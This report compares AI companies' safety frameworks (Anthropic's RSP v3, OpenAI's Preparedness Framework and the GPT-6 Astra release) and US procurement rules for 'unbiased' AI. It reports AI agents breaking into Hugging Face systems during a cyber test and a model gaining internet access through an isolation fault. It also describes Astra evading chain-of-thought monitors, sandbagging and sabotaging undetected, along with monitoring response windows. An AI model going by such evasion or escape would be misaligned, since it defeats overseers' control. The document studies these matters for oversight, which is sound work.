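The rewrite affects what Anthropic must do when its models become more dangerous, but Williams and Freund point out that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. The rewrite also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed for continuing assessment. Anthropic gave no reason for these removals in the new text. Two months later, it launched Project Glasswing because of the danger posed by Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills.

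Just before the rewrite, Anthropic was finding the threshold for AI research harder to apply. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Because of that doubt, it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work, which contained much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

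Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished that threshold. The remaining threshold applies when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had earlier estimated that pace at about 35 times a year by multiplying the annual gains from computing power (4.2 times), algorithmic efficiency (2.8 times) and improvements made after training (3 times). Two years of progress in one would therefore mean growth of 35 squared, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000 times. Version 3.0 partly fills the gap below this threshold with a new category for sabotage. In this category, Anthropic must describe its models' capabilities and behaviour and how it monitors them, but it doesn't guarantee that the risk will stay low.

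### When Anthropic would still delay a model

An appendix to version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors. The first is when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

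Neither duty applies if even one competitor at the frontier is careless, or if Anthropic lacks clear or strong evidence about other companies, which it concedes will often be the case. Uncertainty about competitors therefore leaves the company free to go ahead under version 3.0. Version 2.2 had made uncertainty a reason for caution by requiring Anthropic to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it.

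The term "highly capable" narrows the duties further. For now Anthropic applies it only to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. A model that could help an expert team build a new biological weapon, but couldn't accelerate AI research that much, would trigger neither duty. Anthropic would have to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers about the threat, but the appendix would not require it to hold the model back.

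Competitors can also raise Anthropic's standards. If one of them adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a "significant effort" to do so, though it does not necessarily have to delay a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome this provision.

### Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Version 3.0 replaces some of the lost commitments with public disclosure. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap publicly lists goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards against misuse, and policy. One goal is to automate attacks on Anthropic's own safeguards and find more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments". The company intends to grade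 its own progress and to avoid making goals easier simply because it has missed them.

By April Anthropic had reported meeting two goals. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These were early steps, and the research projects could still fail.

A Risk Report covers every publicly available model, plus internal models that pose significant additional risks. It must set out the dangers Anthropic considered, its test results and safeguards, the risk that remains, and why the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved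 by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Otherwise the decision is made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a safety researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board or trust decide whether a report meets that description. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete report and publish their criticisms. When version 3.0 came out, none of Anthropic's models required such a review, though the company was running trials of the process.

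### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed the rule before any model had required a pause, which is more open than waiting until one was due.

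The old policy already allowed for this problem through its exception for rivals. Williams and Freund think that relying on the exception would have been worse than dropping the pledge, because Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Anthropic still has that incentive under Version 3.0, because it can justify a release by comparing itself with competitors, though it must at least publish the comparison.

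Anthropic also found thresholds harder to measure than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models arrive before they finish. The difficulty of measurement explains why Anthropic struggled to convince other companies and governments, but it is a weaker reason for giving up the pledge. The old policy already required Anthropic to add safeguards in doubtful cases, which the company reports it did, and the new policy doesn't specify better tests.

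The RAND report Anthropic cited doesn't show that the next safeguards in its old policy were impossible for one company to build. The report calls SL5, a security level meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible", but the next step in the old policy was the ASL-4 security standard, which Williams and Freund equate with the lower SL4. SL5 is still somewhat relevant, because version 2.2 of the policy warned that its highest AI research threshold might need more than ASL-4.

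Politics affected the pledge mainly through the absence of regulation. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models approached the thresholds, and it blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" when they didn't. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by one of the people behind the original policy, describes a related hope. Voluntary policies would become a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and they "might be the best we could get" if it was weak. By that reasoning, voluntary commitments matter most when governments do little, but Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause under those conditions.

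### The critics' case

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* overstated the old rule by describing it as a binary trigger that would stop training once a model reached a threshold, unless Anthropic could be certain of safety. Version 2.2 never demanded certainty, it allowed temporary safeguards, and its training pause depended only on the security of the weights. Semafor was right that Anthropic had dropped the pledge. It quoted an executive's statement to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

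The firmness of the pledge is disputed, but readers had good grounds to take it as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes the company as moving away from "implied" commitments to pause, according to Williams and Freund, but the wording was explicit. Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" in the 2023 policy, and in version 2.2 it wrote that "we will pause training" until the required security was in place. Anthropic can fairly reply that version 2.2 also contained the exception for rivals, but it put that exception in a footnote.

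The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, summarized the new position as no longer promising to withhold potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". The condition in the appendix is easier to meet, because Anthropic's duty to delay ends once it stops believing that it has a significant lead, even if no competitor has released anything.

Williams and Freund also feared at first that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks might weaken theirs without adding Risk Reports. They later came to see the update more favourably, mainly because they think the Roadmap and Risk Reports make the company more transparent. Losing the pledge worried them less than it did others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They think an honest statement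 of the company's limits is better than a promise it wouldn't keep. That argument is strong if they are right about what Anthropic would have done. But a public pledge also makes it more embarrassing for a company not to pause, and admitting to high risk in a Risk Report while defending a release probably won't have the same effect.

### The meeting with the defence secretary

Version 3.0 took effect on the day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Hegseth during their dispute over military use of Claude. The shared date alone doesn't show a connection, and neither Anthropic's post explaining the new version nor the analysis by Williams and Freund mentions the dispute. Neither version of the Responsible Scaling Policy contained the two use restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed, so the rewrite did not meet the Pentagon's demand.

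### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, effective 2 April, clarified that the AI research threshold refers to a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This doesn't restore the pledge, because Anthropic could stop its own work without a policy permitting it.

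At the end of April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May, and version 3.4 revised the one for automated research. Anthropic said that in both cases the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps the appendix on competitors but changes which employees can check a Risk Report. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had promised the complete text to all staff with regular clearance, partly so that they could object if the public version hid too much. Now it has to share the complete text with at least 200 employees. In return, the public version must show where the company has removed material. Version 3.4 also allows a report to cover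 a period that ends before its publication date, so the Risk Report that Anthropic published on 14 August stops at 15 July.

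## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the release of GPT-6 Astra

No model had required Anthropic to pause by the time it dropped its pledge to do so, but OpenAI had to apply its rules to an actual model. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, which it was still developing, might have reached the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has worked out adequate safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after reaching that conclusion.

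### High and Critical capability

OpenAI published a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers catastrophes on the same scale as Anthropic's policy, though it counts grave injuries as well as deaths. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools available in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with influencing these criteria. Persuasion didn't meet the criteria, so OpenAI moved it out of the framework and into its ordinary rules for models and users.

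A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate either complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

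OpenAI must meet security standards while it develops a model rated High for cyber capability. Before using the model on a large scale inside the company, it must add safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developer's intentions. Before releasing the model, it must add safeguards against misuse. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards and security standards. The safeguards must also sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

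The 2025 text gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but the word "expect" makes this a goal rather than a requirement.

### Who decides that the safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI starts with automated tests that have preset warning scores. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, which can ask for deeper tests by human experts or outside organisations. A second report covers the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group and can decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

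The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without defining that standard numerically. OpenAI must choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a pass mark, but it does not have to publish the mark. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version's structure but objected that it set no level of assurance for the safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment".

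Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing a high-risk one with safeguards. The change is probably smaller than it sounds. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, so a dangerous model could presumably receive a lower score. The company now calls that method flawed and assesses each safeguard separately.

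### The clause on rivals

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may also "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for a kind of capability if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its own safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support its claim that they are.

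Fortune summarised this as a willingness to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could have that result, but it lowers the safeguards OpenAI needs without removing them. A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can already download a model that writes working attacks, withholding a similar one protects few people and keeps a useful tool from defenders.

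The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks. Once one careless release has raised the existing risk, each later release adds little by comparison. Several companies could each justify a release this way and together add a great deal of risk. The minimum standard also depends on the least careful company. If, hypothetically, OpenAI normally required its safeguards to stop 95 per cent of harmful requests and a rival's stopped 60 per cent, OpenAI could lower its requirement to any figure above 60 and still meet the condition that it stay more protective. The need for rigorous confirmation is probably the strongest limit, because outsiders can see little of how a company protects its models.

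Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk already posed by other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight it gave this risk or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It could therefore accept weaker protection because of a competitor without using the clause.

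OpenAI's safeguards apply in full unless it has evidence that a rival is careless, and none of its four main safety posts on Astra invokes this exception. Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, requires it to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors.

### Astra's route to release

The table sets OpenAI's decisions beside the framework, which was the April 2025 version throughout.

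| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required | What it left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | Stopped research runs that could execute code or use internet tools; paused some frontier training for two weeks | For High cyber models, secure development and safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use | Whether a test run counts as large-scale internal use |
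| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical; paused Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | Extra safeguards for a model likely to become Critical, and a halt for one that has | How to treat a model that might already be Critical |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | A halt for a Critical model until OpenAI had specified strong enough standards | Whether the new controls were strong enough |
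| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical | A decision based on all the available evidence | How much evidence is enough |
| 3 September | Released Astra with its strongest cyber functions restricted | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | How much remaining risk is acceptable |

In the July incident, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. Its research runs had less protection, and it admitted that it hadn't monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

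The framework had a similar gap. It required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a High cyber model, and OpenAI could have read this requirement as not covering a test. But the framework also warned that a model able to escape its isolated test environment, or "sandbox", could undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described its new rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It now required stronger isolation for any program that runs model-written code. It also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

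The monitoring starts with detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces. The detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after the first detection. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models.

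These rules are easier to test than the framework because they include time limits and a consequence. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described this as a rewrite of a document that largely dated from 2023, and reported that OpenAI said the tighter rules were not solely a response to Hugging Face.

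#### Was the halt a halt?

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI paused only the internal work that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls, and it extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slower development as required by the framework, but the framework required a halt for a Critical model.

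OpenAI could argue either that Astra had not yet crossed the threshold, so the halt didn't apply, or that its new controls met the Critical standard, which would have ended the halt for any work that used them. Its posts don't make clear which argument it relied on. The framework has no general rule for doubtful cases, whereas under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic treated a model as above a threshold until the company could show otherwise.

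The question matters in practice because on 28 August OpenAI resumed the run for a future version of Astra, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. By then it had put new safety and security requirements in place, so it may well have complied. But it hadn't published the framework update it had expected to make first, and outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the new controls against.

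### The evidence behind the Critical designation

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated Astra Critical. The model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

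The framework's definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but the published examples cover only a few. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued that Astra had not met the definition. OpenAI decided that it had, even though this meant more safeguards and a slower release.

The evidence for those safeguards is harder to judge. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate software to detect abuse and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky, so the chance of getting harmful help should be lower than the remaining 8.5 per cent. But *Path to Astra* gives no pass mark for the refusal test, so readers can't tell whether 91.5 per cent was comfortably or barely enough.

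OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard security tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

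### The release, and what monitors might miss

OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation. It initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The framework lists this kind of restriction as a possible safeguard, on the grounds that trusted users are unlikely to cause severe harm. The restriction was a compromise between withholding the model and giving everyone its full abilities. It depends on OpenAI choosing its testers well and on the ordinary version continuing to refuse dangerous requests.

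Outsiders had only two days to examine the designation before the release. OpenAI had been preparing safeguards since at least 7 August, so it did not rush the whole process into those two days. But it promised the detailed test results only for launch day, and the framework requires no waiting period. Under the framework, OpenAI also decides whether a release needs independent testing and whether that testing is feasible.

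OpenAI did publish some unfavourable results. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage without being detected.

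These results matter because monitoring was one of OpenAI's main protections against misalignment. The framework suggests that if a dangerous model can undermine safeguards, the argument for those safeguards should hold up despite that ability, but OpenAI lists this only as a "potential response".

OpenAI responded that the worrying results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. Its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely to break the rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the claim that Astra was an improvement, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining risk was acceptable, because Astra was also much better at cyberattacks and could evade the monitors when it tried.

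### GPT-6.1 Astra and the proposal for safety cases

On 20 September, a research model in training got limited internet access through a fault in the network's isolation. OpenAI again stopped work, halting training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI also built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens the last step of a response, but staff or monitors still have to notice the problem first.

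According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. The Preparedness Framework sets no numerical limit on the risk that OpenAI will accept, so this decision too rested on the company's judgement. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI would delay a release for safety, but it doesn't show how far a model must fall short of the standards before the company does so.

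Also on 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests that these documents should ideally become safety cases, which are structured arguments about a system's risks, backed by evidence. Regulators and engineers already use safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

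A safety case for a training run would have to explain why the model is unlikely to misbehave, why it couldn't escape if it did, and how staff would find out. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. Developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating, have their own models attack the sandbox to find its weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter. An alarm would pause a run automatically. Developers would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and decide how much of this awareness would stop further work.

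The proposal would apply earlier than most of the framework. The framework requires safeguards against misuse of a High model only before release, while the proposal would require a safety case before further training at any capability level. This timing would suit the July and September incidents, which both happened before any release. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and a model can still cause harm once staff or customers use it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI's unpredictable abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation. OpenAI says that by November it had introduced safety cases and begun to require a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

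### Who can check OpenAI's safety cases

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. The agreements came as California sued OpenAI, with the state's attorney general alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control".

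Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators' agreements with OpenAI fell well short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators appeared able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

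The publication terms are better than those METR had for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had to approve the post. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm anything it learns only from conversations with staff, but it can report a refusal to do so. These assessors can therefore test some of OpenAI's claims, though they can't stop a training run or a release.

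### The framework in December 2026

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of the framework it promised in August. The April 2025 text still contains the clause on rivals and specifies no safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year, but a review doesn't have to produce a new text.

In May 2026 the company published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. When introducing it, the company called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has described its stricter practices since July mostly in blog posts. These practices may protect people better than the framework does, but an outsider has to piece together several posts to learn which rules apply to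 a given model.

OpenAI has meanwhile asked its competitors to accept common limits. In a post on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for shared standards. The clause on rivals deals with the same pressure by letting OpenAI lower its safeguards when a competitor is careless, whereas a common standard would require the competitor to raise its own.

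In its proposal, OpenAI suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as the closest thing to an IQ score for models and published its own progress on the measure despite the commercial sensitivity. Perplexity may be useful for comparing general ability if every company uses the same text, but it can't show whether a model will attack a computer network or hide its reasoning from a monitor. Developers would need other tests for the safeguards. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models, and Astra had done worse than its predecessor in this area.

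## The federal requirement for ideologically neutral language models

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own safety frameworks, so each company could decide what its words meant. In July 2025 President Donald Trump used the government's power as a customer to impose a requirement from outside, ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Officials have since turned that order into a list of documents and then into contract clauses, but their government-wide rules still don't set a score that a model must reach.

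### The order of July 2025

Trump presented the order in openly political terms: "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). "Woke" is a critics' word for progressive views on race and gender. Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology and gives three examples of its effects. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers in images users requested. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

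The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its responses to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them.

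That exception makes the neutrality principle partly a disclosure rule. A supplier can meet the order's duty to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the model's specifications, evaluations or system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). Trump also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies manage their spending, to allow for technical limitations and avoid "over-prescription". Some of the vagueness in the later rules is therefore deliberate.

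### What memorandum M-26-04 asks of suppliers

OMB had 120 days to write guidance and took 141. On 11 December 2025, its director, Russell Vought, sent agencies memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum repeats the two principles almost word for word but drops "such as DEI", the only example of a dogma. Without that phrase, the wording treats left and right alike but no longer illustrates what counts as a dogma.

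The memorandum covers every large language model that a federal agency buys, however the agency uses it. It exempts national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also exempts models that a contractor uses for its own administration. Agencies should check for themselves that models under a free open-source licence fit the principles. They need to follow the guidance for image generators only "where practicable", so the rule is weaker for images, which feature in two of the order's three examples.

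An agency must ask every supplier of a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Many developers already publish most of this for their ordinary customers, so a supplier could probably meet the minimum without running a new test.

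An agency can ask for more information if the planned use calls for it, such as use by the public. This enhanced set includes system prompts, content filters, the supplier's bias tests and methods, and any changes a reseller has made. It also includes training done outside the United States and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, though these reveal more about a model's origin than its politics. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) concludes that the federal rules treat system prompts as an optional disclosure. An agency could therefore buy a model without seeing the instructions most likely to show a deliberate slant.

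Vought tells agencies to label the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which gives them grounds to terminate a contract for default. But his memorandum, M-26-04, reserves termination for a supplier that refuses to correct an identified failure, so one biased answer wouldn't be enough. Trump's order also calls for contracts that make the supplier pay to remove the model after a termination, but M-26-04 doesn't repeat that term. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), advised suppliers to review the new clauses carefully because of the legal risk.

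The terms applied to new solicitations immediately. By 11 March 2026 agencies had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. They should amend existing contracts, "to the extent practicable", before using any option to extend them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy issued its acquisition letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), on 8 May, two months after the deadline. The letter requires the department's contracting officers to first determine whether a purchase involves AI. If it does, the office requesting the system assesses its likely effects, including those on privacy and civil rights, and rates its impact as low, moderate or high.

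The high-impact category comes from M-25-21, an April 2025 OMB memorandum on how agencies use AI. It covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health, safety, or access to housing and credit. M-25-21 had already required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish their uses of AI every year. The Energy Department must obtain that officer's written agreement, a legal review, cybersecurity approval and, where relevant, a privacy review before it awards a contract for a high-impact system. These checks depend on how the agency uses a system, whereas the neutrality rule applies even to a language model that only summarises routine reports.

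The department's clause loosens the truth-seeking principle by requiring only that the system be "oriented toward" accurate outputs and that the contractor use reasonable processes to promote them. It also tightens the neutrality principle, since the system must not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." That wording covers unintended slant and makes no exception for slant the developer has disclosed.

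The clause's requirements for accuracy and neutrality between viewpoints can conflict. If a user asks whether the moon landings were faked, an accurate answer disfavours the view that they were, and the clause has no rule for which requirement prevails. A sensible contracting officer would accept the accurate answer, but disputes are more likely where the evidence is mixed.

Contractors must pass the clause down to subcontractors at every tier. For now, the letter excludes management and operating contracts, including those for running the department's national laboratories, because the department found the policy hard to apply to research.

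The Pentagon, which also has its own "model objectivity" criterion, followed with guidance in October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that its buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase, although compliance with the principles is mandatory. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the guidance gives a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the rules.

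### The missing measure and level

The table applies the five parts of a requirement to the memorandum and the Energy Department's clause.

| Part | M-26-04 | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Processes that promote accuracy; neutral default behaviour |
| Measure | None required; prompt pairs offered as an example | Tests "reasonably designed" to detect bias, with prompt pairs "where feasible" |
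| Level | None | None |
| Evidence | The supplier's documents, plus test results if the agency asks | The supplier's documents and a yearly check, with results on request |
| Consequence | Termination if the supplier refuses to correct a failure | Time to correct, then withheld payment, suspended functions or termination |

The department's letter tells contracting officers to include minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance but gives no figures. For bias, it calls only for testing and a plan to reduce any bias the tests find. If a supplier reported that its model favoured one side in 8 per cent of test cases, the officer would have no agreed figure to compare that with.

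It also isn't clear who writes the tests. The clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which could mean that either the contractor or the government chooses the questions. A contractor that writes its own questions can avoid the ones its model handles badly.

### How researchers measure political slant

Each prompt pair in the table consists of two requests that differ only in their politics, such as a request for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy and the same request for Democratic policy. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of six models with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six, graded whether the two answers in each pair showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok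 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

Anthropic tested its own products against its rivals' under different conditions. Claude ran with instructions that encourage even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts. Anthropic disclosed this difference and published the test so that others could repeat it. It also acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

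*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for less visible bias. It scores how helpfully a model answers requests from each side and whether it uses the same tone and framing for both, judged against a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats. In one example, a model asked to criticise Christianity gave a long list of harms, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and instead criticised particular laws and movements.

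GPT-5.5 scored 90 per cent on Anthropic's pairs in this study but only 38 per cent for consistent tone and framing. A buyer who required 80 per cent would accept it on the first measure and reject it on the second. GPT-5.5 was also the judge for the published results, including its own, though Phan and colleagues found that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

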